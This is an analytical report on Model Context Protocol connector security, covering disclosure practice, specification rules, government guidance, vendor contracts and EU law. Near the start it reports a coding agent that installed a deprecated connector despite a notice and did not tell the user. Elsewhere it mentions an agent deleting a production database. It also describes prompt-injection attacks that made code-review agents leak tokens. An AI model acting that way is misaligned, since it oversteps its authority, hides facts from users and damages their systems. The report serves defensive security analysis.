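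Abandoned connectors are another problem because nobody is left to fix them. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) reports research by the security company Glow on sessions in which coding agents installed or suggested retired connectors. In 98% of these sessions, the agent had apparently taken the old name from the model's training data. In one session, the agent read a notice that the package was deprecated, installed it anyway and did not tell the user.

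Glow found four high-severity flaws in Anthropic's retired sample connectors. One, in a connector for controlling a web browser, could let planted text start any program on the computer. The maintainers closed the report as out of scope because they had archived the connector in May 2025. A Model Context Protocol policy calls these connectors educational examples and excludes their repository from vulnerability reporting.

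That policy makes sense for sample code, but people kept using the samples. The retired packages that Glow counted had more than 17.3 million downloads after July 2025. Many of those downloads were probably automated, and not every package had one of the four flaws. The flaws have no CVE numbers, so a company that scans for known flaws will not find them. The maintainers said they would consider marking the package as deprecated, which would warn users but not prevent installation.

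### Langflow: three notices about one setting

Langflow handles its vulnerability reports through IBM. OX Security's research had already covered Langflow's automatic login, which gave any visitor a superuser session with full control. The setting was on by default, although according to its description in the code, it "should only be used in development environments".

IBM published three notices involving this setting in four months. IBM (2026) warned on 2 July that an attacker could combine automatic login with another function to run code on default installations, and told users to upgrade to version 1.10.1. A separate CVE record for the login itself followed on 17 July, under a number IBM had reserved on 20 May, according to Lutra Security's *Unauthenticated Superuser Token Issuance via Auto-Login Endpoint* (2026). IBM's matching *Security Bulletin* explained that the setting's default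 let anyone who could reach the server obtain a superuser token valid for 365 days.

Trent (2026) points out in *MCP as the New Attack Surface* that the fixes shortened the life of the tokens but still let anonymous visitors obtain them. A shorter life limits the use of an old stolen token but does little against an attacker who can request a new one.

IBM published the third notice on 28 October. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) reports that the notice covered four flaws, two of them scored 9.8, in every release from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. IBM described one of the four as "an incomplete remediation of an auto-login security control". Another let an attacker without an account run code through the function that lists a server's MCP tools.

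Version 1.13.0, which turned automatic login off by default, had come out on 22 October, about five months after IBM reserved the number for the login flaw. The delay mattered because in August CISA had added the flaw from the 2 July notice to its list of actively exploited flaws. With the new default, administrators who rely on automatic login have to set up a password before they upgrade, or they may lock themselves out.

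The October notice was precise about versions but did not specify whether servers with automatic login already turned off were vulnerable, and it offered no workaround for servers that could not upgrade. Users could also pick the wrong update, because version 1.12.8 came out on the same day as 1.13.0 and still had the flaws. A day after the notice, IBM published CVE records for 29 more Langflow flaws, which made it easy to miss that one default deserved attention first.

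Another IBM *Security Bulletin* describes MCP projects in Langflow whose default authentication setting was "none". Under some configurations, Langflow treated anonymous callers to these projects as the superuser. As with automatic login, IBM called this an incomplete fix of an earlier problem.

### Mittwald: quick notice without the flaw

Mittwald, a German company that hosts websites for web agencies, ran a remote MCP server that let customers' AI assistants manage their hosting. According to the company's incident report, summarised in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026), an attacker first tested a flaw in the server on 21 October 2026 and exploited it on 27 October. Mittwald noticed unusual behaviour on 4 November and switched the server off.

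The attacker had read customers' session tokens, which prove that a user has already logged in. Each token gave its owner's full rights to every project the owner could access. Mittwald counted 56 compromised projects. It revoked all the tokens and blocked customers' API keys as a precaution.

Mittwald told the public on 7 November, three days after discovering the attack, and began emailing the customers who had used the MCP server. According to KIberblick's *Mittwald* (2026), the company's FAQ advised anyone who had used the server after 27 October to assume a compromise, look for unfamiliar SSH accounts (which give direct access to a server) and replace any passwords for other services stored in their projects. This advice was useful because repairing the MCP server would not have removed an account that the attacker had created in a customer's project. Mittwald also gave agencies template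 messages for their own clients, who might otherwise have heard nothing.

People outside Mittwald learned much less. In *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host*, Martin (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the flaw was in the company's own code or in open-source MCP libraries. If it was in a library, other companies could have the same flaw. Mittwald promised a detailed account for the following week but had not published one by 13 November.

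Mittwald had some reason to wait before publishing details. Attackers struck again in the night before 12 November, this time through a flaw in the company's website, and Mittwald shut down several systems for a second time. If the earlier flaw was in a library, publishing the details before a fix existed would also have endangered other companies. Mittwald could still have told the library's maintainers privately and announced that it had done so, or, if the flaw was in its own code, said so. Mittwald did claim in its report that the attacker used AI tools, but the only evidence was the speed of the steps in its logs.

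Mittwald named a flaw as the cause and did not discuss whether customers could have limited an assistant's access to one project. A token with that limit would not have prevented the theft, but it would have reduced the potential loss for an agency with dozens of projects.

### One kind of flaw at five organisations

The flaw Mohiuddin reported to Google was server-side request forgery, which Kraishan's registry scan listed as unvalidated fetch. It can expose systems inside an organisation's network.

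Mohiuddin found the same type of flaw in MCP servers from five organisations, including the bank JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's interministerial digital directorate (DINUM) and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. All five fixed it separately. In May 2026 he had predicted that teams with no code in common would keep making this mistake, and in October he presented the five fixes as confirmation. They are good evidence that the mistake is common, though a researcher looking for a particular kind of flaw will naturally find more of it.

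JPMorgan's case shows why a warning about one connector may not help users of another. By Mohiuddin's account, the bank adapted its connector from an Amazon Web Services project that never fetched addresses supplied by a caller. JPMorgan's version had two tools that fetched content, and only one checked the address against a list of permitted sites. Because the flaw was not in the original project, an advisory from Amazon could not have covered it.

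Nobody was responsible for warning users of similar servers. Google's advisory names the product it covers, and a scanner will match it only to that product. Mohiuddin gave the wider warning in an update on his website, which the press then reported. Many more people may need that warning, since Kraishan's corrected estimate is that about 136 of the scanned registry servers have this weakness, and one of Laravel's two September advisories describes a similar flaw.

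Mohiuddin also reported that five US federal MCP servers, including one for veterans' benefit claims, still had unresolved findings in October. Naming them puts pressure on the agencies and warns users, but it also shows attackers where to look.

| Disclosure | How soon | Who heard | Detail | Was the default named as the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | Six days after the fix, but five months after IBM reserved the first login flaw's number | Readers of IBM's notices and users of scanners | Versions and severity, but not whether turning off automatic login was enough | Yes, in July |
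| Mittwald | Three days after detection | Affected customers by email, and the public | Dates, what the tokens opened and what to do, but not the flaw | No |
| Shared flaw | Pattern described in May, five fixes in October | Users of Google's product through its advisory, others mainly through Mohiuddin and the press | Full for Google, brief for the rest | In effect, since Google's advisory cites missing restrictions on addresses |

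Mittwald served its own customers best, because they quickly learned what to do. Google's advisory was more useful to everyone else, because other developers could read it and check for the same missing restriction. IBM identified the unsafe default early, so its delay in changing it until October is harder to excuse.

### Paid reports without an advisory

AI vendors have paid for reports of agent flaws without publishing a security advisory. In April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan described prompt injection attacks on Anthropic, Google and GitHub agents that review code or handle issues on GitHub. Text in a pull request or comment could lead the agents to reveal access tokens. All three companies paid Guan a reward, including $100 from Anthropic and $500 from GitHub, but none published an advisory or assigned a CVE number.

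The vendors' responses suggest that they saw the problem as a known limitation. GitHub at first called it a known issue that it could not reproduce. Anthropic warns in its documentation that its tool is not hardened against prompt injection and should review only trusted contributions. A vendor that takes this view has no fixed version to announce, and may fear that an advisory would wrongly suggest the danger had passed.

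But paying for a report admits that it was useful, and the people running the agent could have used the same information. Some of them stay on one version for months so that updates do not break their work. They have no reason to reread the documentation, but an advisory could reach them through their scanner. It could also state plainly that the risk remains and list the permissions to remove.

### What agent developers disclose

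Few developers publish much about the safety of their agents. The 2025 AI Agent Index, released by academic researchers in February 2026, documented 30 widely used agents from public information and correspondence with their developers. It found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of the agents and no information about third-party testing for 23.

Developers may run tests without publishing the results, so these numbers measure disclosure rather than safety. Unpublished results are still of little use to a company choosing an agent. The numbers describe the end of 2025, and some developers may have published more since.

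The gap is wider for outside tools, because a safety test normally covers an agent with a particular set of connectors and customers then add others. Even a developer that published all its test results could not report how its agent behaves with a helpdesk connector written after the tests. It could still publish which connectors it tested, what permissions they had by default and whether it reviews the connectors in its own directory.

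### Coordinated fixes, incident databases and new numbers

The Model Context Protocol security policy requires whoever receives a report about one official developer kit to assess whether the others have the same problem, because the kits often implement the same patterns. For example, GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package* lists a flaw in the Python kit, which passed on credentials when a connector redirected it to another website, and one of the TypeScript kit's five October advisories describes the same behaviour.

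Checking other kits is not enough if an old flaw can return in a new version. The first generation of the TypeScript kit already had the flaw that sent one user's answer to another, and releasealert.dev's *modelcontextprotocol/typescript-sdk* records that version 1.26.0 fixed it. The flaw came back in version 2.0.0. The official examples for several add-on packages showed the unsafe pattern, so many developers probably copied it. The rule also covers only the official kits, so it would not have connected JPMorgan's flaw with Google's.

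A common vocabulary would make such connections easier to see. In January 2026, the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, published a classification of MCP security risks. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Extensive Taxonomy for Model Context Protocol Security* (2026) presents it as a way to identify and reduce those risks. If advisories used the same categories, a developer could search for every known case of one mistake, but someone would still have to notify people of each flaw.

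Incident databases can include harm that CVE records leave out. The AI Incident Database lists the PocketOS deletion, which has no CVE number because Railway's API worked as designed. Such an entry gives people who design or buy agents a record of what happened. A company usually can't use it to check whether its own systems are at risk, because it is organised around past harm rather than products and versions.

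*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a separate system for reporting AI flaws, with a standard report form, legal protection for people who test AI systems in good faith, and a shared centre that would pass each report to every company it might affect. Such a centre could have sent Mohiuddin's first report to other makers of MCP servers, instead of leaving him to approach them one at a time. It would need to decide who receives reports of unfixed flaws, because every additional recipient could leak them.

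The AI Vulnerability Database, a volunteer project, already gives AI flaws their own identifiers, including failures that are not ordinary software bugs. But the scanners companies use are built around CVE numbers, so a new series of identifiers would reach few users until the scanners supported it.

The existing catalogue may also be more flexible than vendors' practice suggests. In 2025, Microsoft assigned CVE-2025-32711 to a prompt injection flaw in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant and fixed it on its own servers, so customers did not need to act. The flaw was in a remote service with no version to update, and the attack was made of ordinary text. These are two of the features that supposedly keep agent flaws out of the catalogue.

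## What the MCP specification and government guidance require

The MCP specification sets the rules for all connectors that use MCP, and its maintainers have issued five versions. The first had no login rules. The latest has detailed ones, but login is still optional, and the rules apply only to connectors that use it.

In the Model Context Protocol specification, "MUST" marks a requirement, "SHOULD" marks a recommendation, and "MAY" leaves the choice to the developer. The words have these meanings only when written in all capitals.

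### How the login rules grew

Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2024) left login out of the core specification and let hosts and connectors agree on their own methods. The second version, in March 2025, added login rules based on OAuth. A connector that adopted them had to reject invalid and expired tokens, but it did not have to check whether a token was meant for a different connector.

The June 2025 version closed that gap by requiring connectors to reject tokens meant for others. It also required hosts to name the connector they wanted a token for, to stop malicious servers from obtaining access tokens, according to the Model Context Protocol changelog. The November 2025 version added a way to start with few scopes and request more later. According to Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026), it also calls for the user's explicit consent before a host installs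 or runs a local connector.

| Version | Login | Which connector a token is for | Consent | Scopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | No rules | No rules | General principle that users approve tool calls | No rules |
| March 2025 | Optional, using OAuth | No rules | Same principle | No rule on which to request |
| June 2025 | Optional | Host must name the connector, which must reject tokens meant for others | Same principle | Left mostly to hosts and connectors |
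| November 2025 | Optional | As before | Adds approval before a local connector starts | Recommends starting small and adding scopes when needed |
| July 2026 | Optional, with a new check on the login service | As before | Connectors may question the user only while handling a request | Recommends keeping earlier scopes when adding new ones |

Login is optional in MCP, so a server is open unless its developer adds a login. The open servers that researchers counted on the internet therefore did not break MCP's rules just by lacking one.

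The scope rules have a side effect. If the helpdesk agent has a token for reading tickets and tries to close one, the connector refuses and names the missing scope. The host then asks the user to approve a new token. According to the current Model Context Protocol text, the host should request the old scopes together with the new ones. If *S* is the set of scopes the host has requested so far and *C* the set the connector has just named, the next request is for

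*S* ∪ *C*

This keeps the user from losing permissions that other tasks need. But the set of scopes can only grow, because the rule has no step for removing one. For example, an agent that needed to close one ticket in January may still be able to close tickets in June.

The July 2026 version also changed how a host identifies itself to a login service. Hosts had often registered automatically, and a malicious program could do the same. The maintainers now prefer that a host identify itself with a web address where it publishes its name and the addresses to which the login service may send replies. This shows who controls the web address, but not which program on a user's computer is waiting for the reply. A malicious local program can therefore still pose as a well-known host, and under the Model Context Protocol, login services should show extra warnings in such cases.

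New rules reach users slowly. In January 2026, Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed* (2026) described the June 2025 version of the specification as more widely implemented than the November version. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that servers from MCP's first year probably still rely on assumptions the specification has dropped. The maintainers deprecated automatic registration in July 2026, but it will keep working for at least twelve months.

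### Why a token should work at only one connector

Suppose the company in the helpdesk example also has a payroll connector, and both connectors accept tokens from the company's login service. An employee adds a calendar connector from an outside developer and signs in to it through the same service. The host sends a token to the calendar connector with every request, so the outside developer has a copy of the token.

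If the payroll connector checks only that the company's login service issued the token and that it has not expired, the developer can use the copy there to read the employee's pay records, which the employee never approved. The developer did not have to steal the token, because the host supplied it in the normal way.

MCP prevents this in three steps:

1. The host includes the calendar connector's web address when it requests the token.
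2. The login service writes that address into the token as its "audience", the intended recipient.
3. Each connector compares the audience with its own address and refuses tokens meant for others.

The payroll connector would find the calendar connector's address in the token and refuse it.

A different party carries out each step, and the protection fails if any party skips its step. Some login services do not support the second step. The host must still send the address, and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the connector to confirm in another way that the token is meant for it, or reject the token. The official TypeScript developer kit leaves its check for this off by default, so a developer can use the kit and still break one of MCP's firm requirements.

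A connector must also not forward the host's token to the service behind it, and has to obtain a separate one instead. If the helpdesk connector passed the employee's token along, the helpdesk's logs might not show that the request came through the connector, and investigators would struggle to tell which software had closed a ticket. The host could also use the same token to access the helpdesk directly, bypassing any limits the connector had set.

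Token binding does not stop a thief from using a token at the service it was meant for, which is how attackers used Drift's tokens. It also does not prevent a "mix-up" attack, in which an attacker runs one of the many login services a host deals with and tricks the host into sending it a login code issued by a legitimate service. Since July 2026, the host has had to record which login service it chose and compare that with the name in the reply. The check works only if the legitimate service includes its name, which the specification recommends but does not yet require.

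### Tool annotations and their assumed values

A connector can describe each tool with four annotations, which MCP's maintainers introduced in March 2025. A host can use them to decide when to ask the user for approval. Model Context Protocol (2026), a post by the maintainers, lists the values a host should assume if the connector supplies none.

| Annotation | What it tells the host | Assumed if missing |
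|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | No |
| Destructive | The tool's changes may delete or overwrite something | Yes |
| Idempotent | Repeating the same call has no further effect | No |
| Open-world | The tool deals with outside people or content | Yes |

These defaults are cautious because a host that follows them treats an unlabelled tool as one that might delete data. However, many connectors lack annotations, and hosts differ in how strictly they apply the defaults. If a host asks for approval only when a tool is labelled "destructive", it will run unlabelled tools without asking, which is the opposite of what the maintainers intended.

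The "idempotent" annotation became more important in July 2026. If a connection breaks while a tool is running, the host can no longer resume it and has to resend the request as a new one. If an email tool had already sent its message, the new request could send it again. The NSA had pointed out in May that MCP does not itself make repeated requests safe.

The main weakness of annotations is that the connector's author writes them. A malicious connector can label a tool read-only and still delete files with it. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's two creators, asked during the original review how a host could use a label it could not trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted hosts to ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The specification calls annotations hints and requires hosts to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

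Annotations therefore help against mistakes but not against attackers. A company that runs its own connectors can reasonably let read-only tools run without approval. A user who found a connector in a public registry has much less reason to do so. However, the maintainers write that most hosts treat installation as a sign of trust and make no further distinction.

Each annotation describes only one tool, so even an accurate one can't show whether an agent's tools together complete the lethal trifecta. By March 2026, developers had made five proposals for new annotations or related features, including one written jointly by GitHub and OpenAI. Labels for private data and untrusted content would let a host apply stricter approval rules after an agent had read untrusted content. But a malicious connector could still supply false labels, so the maintainers advise relying on network controls and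 sandboxes for firm guarantees.

### The safety principles that MCP cannot enforce

Since the first version, MCP's overview has stated that users must understand and agree to what an agent does, and that hosts must obtain consent before calling any tool. It has also always stated that the protocol cannot enforce these principles. This is because a connector receives the same kind of message whether the user read and approved the call or the host sent it automatically.

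The consent principles in the current Model Context Protocol overview use a lower-case "must", which is not a formal requirement under the specification's convention. The capitalised rule is that developers SHOULD build consent into their applications. Cursor and Claude Code can therefore replace most approval prompts with automatic screening without breaking a formal rule on consent.

### Whether the July 2026 revision moved work to developers

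Before July 2026, a host using a remote connector opened a session and then sent the session's identifier with each request. A company that ran its connector on several machines had to send all of a host's requests to the same machine or share session records among the machines. The new version has no sessions. Each request contains everything the server needs, so any machine can answer it.

Some tasks still need information from earlier steps. For these, the connector can create a handle, such as a shopping basket number, which the model passes back in later calls. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the change moves security enforcement from the protocol to developers. Kale, who builds agent systems for companies, points out that a handle is text in the conversation. Someone who can insert or read text there, for example through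 prompt injection, might obtain a handle and use it to reach another person's data.

This risk is partly new. Attackers could also steal session identifiers, but hosts kept those out of the model's context, so planted text could not reach them. In their post on the release candidate (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the maintainers describe the handle's visibility as an advantage because a model can reason about handles and combine them across tools.

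Connectors that follow MCP's rules prevent the theft Kale describes. A connector MUST NOT accept a handle as proof of identity, and SHOULD tie each handle to the user who received it. A stolen handle is then useless without that user's token. But a connector without login cannot tell one user from another, so anyone who has the handle may be able to use it. Optional login contributes more to this problem than the loss of sessions does.

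Kale also lists checking every request and refusing tokens meant for another server as consequences of the July revision, but both duties are older. The March 2025 version already required hosts to send the token with every request, even within one session, and the requirement to bind tokens to a specific server dates from June 2025. The specification never provided for checking the token only at the start of a session, as some developers had done.

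Akamai, which sells security services, reached a more balanced conclusion in its analysis of the release candidate, which SiliconANGLE's *New MCP specification kills old risks but opens fresh attack surfaces* (2026) dates to 25 June. Akamai credits the revision with ending session hijacking at the protocol level and unexpected prompts from connectors, but finds that developers now have to build the critical protections themselves. SecurityWeek adds that the protocol is not becoming more vulnerable, but servers that use its new features give attackers more to try. For example, someone could start a resource-intensive background task with one request and then disconnect. Akamai also says the revision eliminates weak authentication, which goes too far while login is optional and the old registration method still works.

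The maintainers made the change mainly for scale. Model Context Protocol (2026) calls it one of developers' most frequent requests in the release notes. The change also has a security benefit that Kale undervalues. Requests over the network now carry the tool's name in a separate header, so a company can block a tool at its network gateway without opening the message. The connector rejects any request whose header and contents don't match.

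Kale is right that removing sessions made some protections harder to build. The maintainers acknowledged this when they dropped a function for listing background tasks because, without sessions, they could not reliably limit the list to one user's tasks. But they left developers to protect handles, and only recommend tying each handle to its user. Requiring this for connectors with login would answer much of the criticism.

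### What the NSA asks for

The NSA's information sheet appeared on 20 May 2026, two months before the revision. In its announcement, NSA (2026) advised organisations to proceed with caution and described the risks as a problem for the whole system rather than for individual parts. The sheet criticises MCP as underspecified and calls for clearer specifications, careful coding and better validation tools so that products are secure by default. It does not list the settings that vendors should turn off before shipping.

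The NSA advises connector authors to check every input for type, size and purpose, give each tool only the access it needs, and log each call with its exact inputs and the identity behind it. It also recommends signing sensitive messages and giving them an expiry time, so that nobody can alter them or resend them later. MCP has no such signatures built in. Connector authors can add them, but they help only if the host's maker agrees to check them.

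Deploying organisations get the most advice about third-party components:

- choose connectors that somebody still maintains, and give new ones the strictest code review the organisation has
- run connectors locally where possible, especially for private data
- offer staff approved connectors through an internal registry
- keep an inventory of every connector with its version, patches and known problems
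- scan the organisation's own network for connectors that lack a login or that nobody approved
- restrict outgoing connections to specific addresses and types of request

The inventory and the preference for maintained software address the abandoned connectors that coding agents keep installing. Limits on outgoing connections could have helped PocketOS, whose agent sent its deletion request directly to Railway, but a developer who uses Railway every day might well have allowed connections to it.

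The NSA's sheet is less reliable on token lifetimes. It says the core specification sets no requirements for managing them, but the November 2025 version it cites requires login services to replace refresh tokens regularly for "public clients", programs that cannot keep a secret, such as most desktop applications. That version also recommends short-lived access tokens. The July revision has since dealt with another of the NSA's concerns, that connectors can make requests of hosts, by allowing these requests only while a connector is answering a request from the host.

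### The joint guidance and whether any of it binds

On 1 May, the NSA and five other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*. In its announcement, CISA (2026) warns that autonomous, interconnected agents can gain excessive privileges and leave it unclear who is accountable.

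The guidance mainly addresses organisations that adopt agents. According to CISA, they should not give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They should manage identities carefully, use several layers of defence, and anticipate likely attacks. They should also monitor agents continuously and include them in their existing security programmes. The advice on access is the most relevant to defaults, because Supabase's connector and Railway's account tokens both gave broad access unless the customer chose narrower access.

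Neither document creates a legal duty. CISA describes the joint guidance as recommendations, and the NSA offers its information "as is", without guarantees. MCP's requirements are voluntary too, since a developer who ignores them can still publish a connector.

The maintainers have some influence over the official developer kits. Under a rule introduced with the July revision, a change to the standard cannot become final until their test suite covers it, and they use the same suite to rate the kits. These tests can confirm that a kit can perform a check, but not that developers have turned it on.

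### Where the lists agree and what a test can show

Two other groups have classified MCP's risks. OWASP, a non-profit known for its rankings of common software weaknesses, has an MCP Top 10 that puts mismanaged tokens and exposed secrets first, according to Dhamsania. Only two of its ten categories concern the text an agent reads, and the rest cover matters such as credentials, scopes and identity. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) has similar categories, including poor identity management, missing access control and badly designed privileges. Another of its categories, failing to separate instructions from other input, covers prompt injection.

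These lists and the NSA's sheet attribute much of the risk to access rather than to the model, but they agree less on the remedy. Dhamsania writes that Microsoft and the NSA both favour a central gateway that checks identity and scope in front of every connector. The NSA suggests proxies and filters, but it warns that security proxies designed for MCP are still immature and should be used cautiously, especially with sensitive data.

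Some of the rules are easy to check from outside, while others depend on access to the operator's systems.

| Rule | Status | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The connector requires a login | Optional in MCP, though the NSA advises scanning for servers without one | Call a tool without a token |
| The connector accepts only its own tokens | MCP requires this if the connector uses login | Present a valid test token meant for another connector |
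| The host requests few scopes | MCP, the NSA and the joint guidance all favour limited access | Compare the scopes requested with what the task needs |
| The host asks before calling a tool | A principle in MCP, without formal force | Watch the host in a test account |
| Annotations are accurate | Optional in MCP | Run a "read-only" tool on test data and look for changes |
| Logs are complete | The NSA recommends this | Make known calls and ask the operator for the log |

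The token test gives the clearest result. A connector that accepts a token meant for another connector breaks the rule, and a buyer can check this without seeing its code. Scopes require more judgement because someone has to decide what access a task needs.

An annotation test can show that a label is wrong, but it can't prove the label is right, because a tool that changes nothing in ten trials may still delete something on the eleventh, and the operator of a remote connector can replace its code the day after the test. Registries and connector directories could still run the test before listing a connector and repeat it later. This would catch honest mistakes and give hosts a better reason to trust a label than the author's word.

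## Who is responsible in contract and in law

MCP's rules and the agencies' guidance give nobody a right to compensation. A company that loses data through an agent has to seek compensation first under its contracts, but vendors' standard contracts leave nearly all of the loss with the customer. Newer laws limit what vendors may sell and which defences they may use, but they do little for a business in PocketOS's position.

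### What the vendors' contracts promise

The model developer Anthropic has *Commercial Terms of Service* for business customers and *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) for individuals. Anysphere's *Terms of Service* apply to its host application, Cursor. Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026) and Vercel's *Terms of Service* set out the positions of the two cloud services.

| Vendor | Outside tools | The agent's actions | Most the vendor will pay |
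|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, business customers | Not responsible for them | The customer decides whether outputs suit its purpose and need human review | The last 12 months' fees |
| Anthropic, individuals | At the user's own risk | The user is responsible for all of them | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
| Anysphere | No warranty | The user bears the risk of code that runs automatically, including data loss | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
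| Railway, enterprise customers | No warranty | The customer answers for all use of its access | The last 12 months' fees, with no limit for fraud, wilful misconduct or gross negligence |
| Vercel | Not responsible for them | They legally bind the customer | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |

Vercel's terms deal with agents most directly, classifying any outside tool that a customer connects as the customer's "electronic agent". The term comes from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, which lets software make a contract, such as an automatic order, without a person reviewing it. Vercel applies the idea more widely. Its head of legal explains in *Updates to Legal Terms* (2026) that a customer who gives a tool an API key is responsible for whatever the tool does, including the costs it runs up.

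Vercel's reason is that it cannot work out afterwards which actions a customer knew about. That is fair, but Vercel also assures customers that they control a tool's access when they connect it, and their control depends on which tokens the service offers. A Railway customer, for example, could not have created an ordinary token just for managing domains.

Under Anysphere's terms, a user who "enables" a feature that runs code without review accepts all the risk. Cursor has since made automatic screening its recommended default, so a user who never changed the setting could argue that they did not enable anything. That argument might fail, because another clause makes users bear all risks of using the tool's suggestions.

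Anthropic tells individual users not to rely on an agent's actions without independently checking that they are accurate. A user can do this with a summary or a draft, but checking a deletion afterwards does not restore the data. For test versions of its business products, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* lower the liability cap to $1,000 or the last 12 months' fees, whichever is less.

### The connector directory

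Under the terms of Anthropic's connector directory, a connector's developer has to cover any claims against Anthropic that arise from the connector. Anthropic may test a listed connector but accepts no duty to monitor it. The developer must accept reports of security flaws and investigate them with reasonable care, but makes this promise to Anthropic rather than to users.

The directory's rules are stricter than MCP's. Anthropic requires tool annotations, which MCP leaves optional, and descriptions that precisely match what each tool does. Developers must also verify that they control the web addresses their connector uses, which would make it harder to impersonate a company, as the publisher of postmark-mcp did. Anthropic says it conducts initial and ongoing reviews, but its user documentation warns that "Verification isn't a security audit".

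A rule in Anthropic's guidance for developers comes close to covering the PocketOS problem. It bars connectors for finance, law, medicine and insurance from allowing irreversible actions without the user's explicit confirmation. The rule does not cover cloud hosting, although deleting a production database is about as irreversible as anything an agent can do.

### Following one loss from party to party

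Suppose a booking company like PocketOS pays $400 a month for hosting on Railway's enterprise terms and $60 a month for Cursor on Anysphere's standard terms. Its agent deletes the live database, nobody can recover it, and the company loses $150,000 in staff time, refunds and departing customers. If *L* is the loss, *E* the part that a contract excludes and *C* the cap, the most the company can claim under that contract is

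min(*L* − *E*, *C*)

The caps are $4,800 for the hosting company and $360 for the coding tool, together about 3% of the loss. The exclusions may matter even more, because Railway's enterprise agreement excludes liability for the loss and recovery of data, lost revenue and the cost of replacement services. The loss that remains after exclusions, *L* − *E*, could therefore be close to zero. The agreement also makes customers responsible for their own backups. Railway gives credits for downtime only when defects in its own service cause it.

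The rental firms have a contract with the booking company, so they would claim from it first. The amount they receive depends on that contract, which may have its own cap. A traveller who arrives to find no car would go to the rental firm.

A rental firm could try to sue the hosting company, Railway, but it has no contract with Railway. Courts in many US states also reject negligence claims for purely financial loss unless the parties have a special relationship. California's Supreme Court applied this rule in the Southern California Gas Leak Cases in 2019, when local businesses sought compensation for income lost after a gas leak. If the rental firm's claim still succeeded, and the booking company had been negligent with its token, Railway's agreement would let Railway recover the money from the booking company. The agreement normally caps what Railway owes the booking company at $4,800,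 but the cap does not apply to this obligation, so the booking company could owe Railway far more.

The model developer is even further removed from the customer, because a company that uses a model through Cursor normally has its contract with Anysphere. Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement*, its contract for business customers, calls the companies that supply its AI models "Key Technology Providers". Anysphere could try to pass a claim on to such a supplier, but under Anthropic's standard business terms it could not recover for lost data. Anthropic promises to defend customers only against outsiders' intellectual property claims.

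PocketOS lost less than the company in this example because Railway recovered the data. It is not publicly known whether PocketOS was on Railway's enterprise agreement or its general terms.

Cursor also moved disputes from arbitration to the Texas courts on 13 August 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026). The new clause covers disputes over earlier events too, so Anysphere could invoke it against a customer whose agent caused damage in April. A court might still refuse to apply it to someone who had agreed to arbitration.

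### When a cap does not hold

The most promising way around a liability cap is to prove gross negligence, an extreme failure to take care. Railway's enterprise agreement expressly removes the cap in that case. Anthropic's business terms contain no such exception. However, California law, which governs those terms for most customers, does not let a company limit its liability for wilful injury. The state's Supreme Court confirmed this in New England Country Foods v. VanLaw in 2025.

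A Railway customer could argue that the company knew deletions were dangerous, because it had built an undo feature for its dashboard and left it out of the API. Railway could answer that scripts relied on immediate deletion and that it told customers to keep backups. The customer would have to show more than ordinary carelessness, and no court has decided this question in a case involving an AI agent.

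The closest test so far involves a faulty software update rather than an agent. In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, and Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike for losses far above the liability cap in their contract. In May 2025, a Georgia judge let Delta's claim of gross negligence go ahead. The ruling shows that a liability cap doesn't always end a case at the start, but it did not establish that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent.

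### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) puts duties on manufacturers that a contract with the customer cannot remove. It covers software and hardware sold in the EU whose expected use includes a data connection to a device or network (Springlex, *Article 2 Scope*). Nearly every connector that runs on a user's computer meets the data connection requirement.

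Under the EU Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers will have to supply their products with a secure default configuration, unless they agree otherwise with a business customer for a custom-made product. They will also have to limit the ways an attacker can get in, protect against unauthorised access and provide security updates. The Act requires each manufacturer to assess the risks of its own product and does not list secure settings, so Supabase's default of write access to every project could be challenged but would not be automatically illegal. Langflow's automatic superuser login would be much harder to defend.

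The rule on components matters for agents because their makers build on other people's code. A manufacturer must take due care that outside components, including free ones, do not weaken its product, and it must report any flaw it finds in a component to whoever maintains that component. A host maker that ships one of MCP's developer kits therefore could not blame the kit for everything that goes wrong.

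According to DLA Piper, the rules on the bodies that assess products apply from 11 June 2026, the reporting duty from 11 September 2026, and most of the other rules from 11 December 2027. The reporting duty covers products sold before December 2027, but the design rules will apply to those products only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them later.

Since September, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has had to send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The reports go to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. The attacks on LiteLLM's connector-testing functions happened a few months before this duty took effect, but similar attacks today would trigger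 it if the product is on sale in the EU.

### Which connectors fall inside the Act

Whether the Act applies usually depends on two distinctions. The first is between products and online services. The Act covers a remote service if the product's manufacturer is responsible for it and the product would lose one of its functions without it. It does not cover other services that people use over the internet, although other EU cybersecurity rules may apply to their operators. The second distinction is between commercial and non-commercial supply, because the Act exempts open-source software that its developers supply outside a commercial activity.

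| Type of software | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
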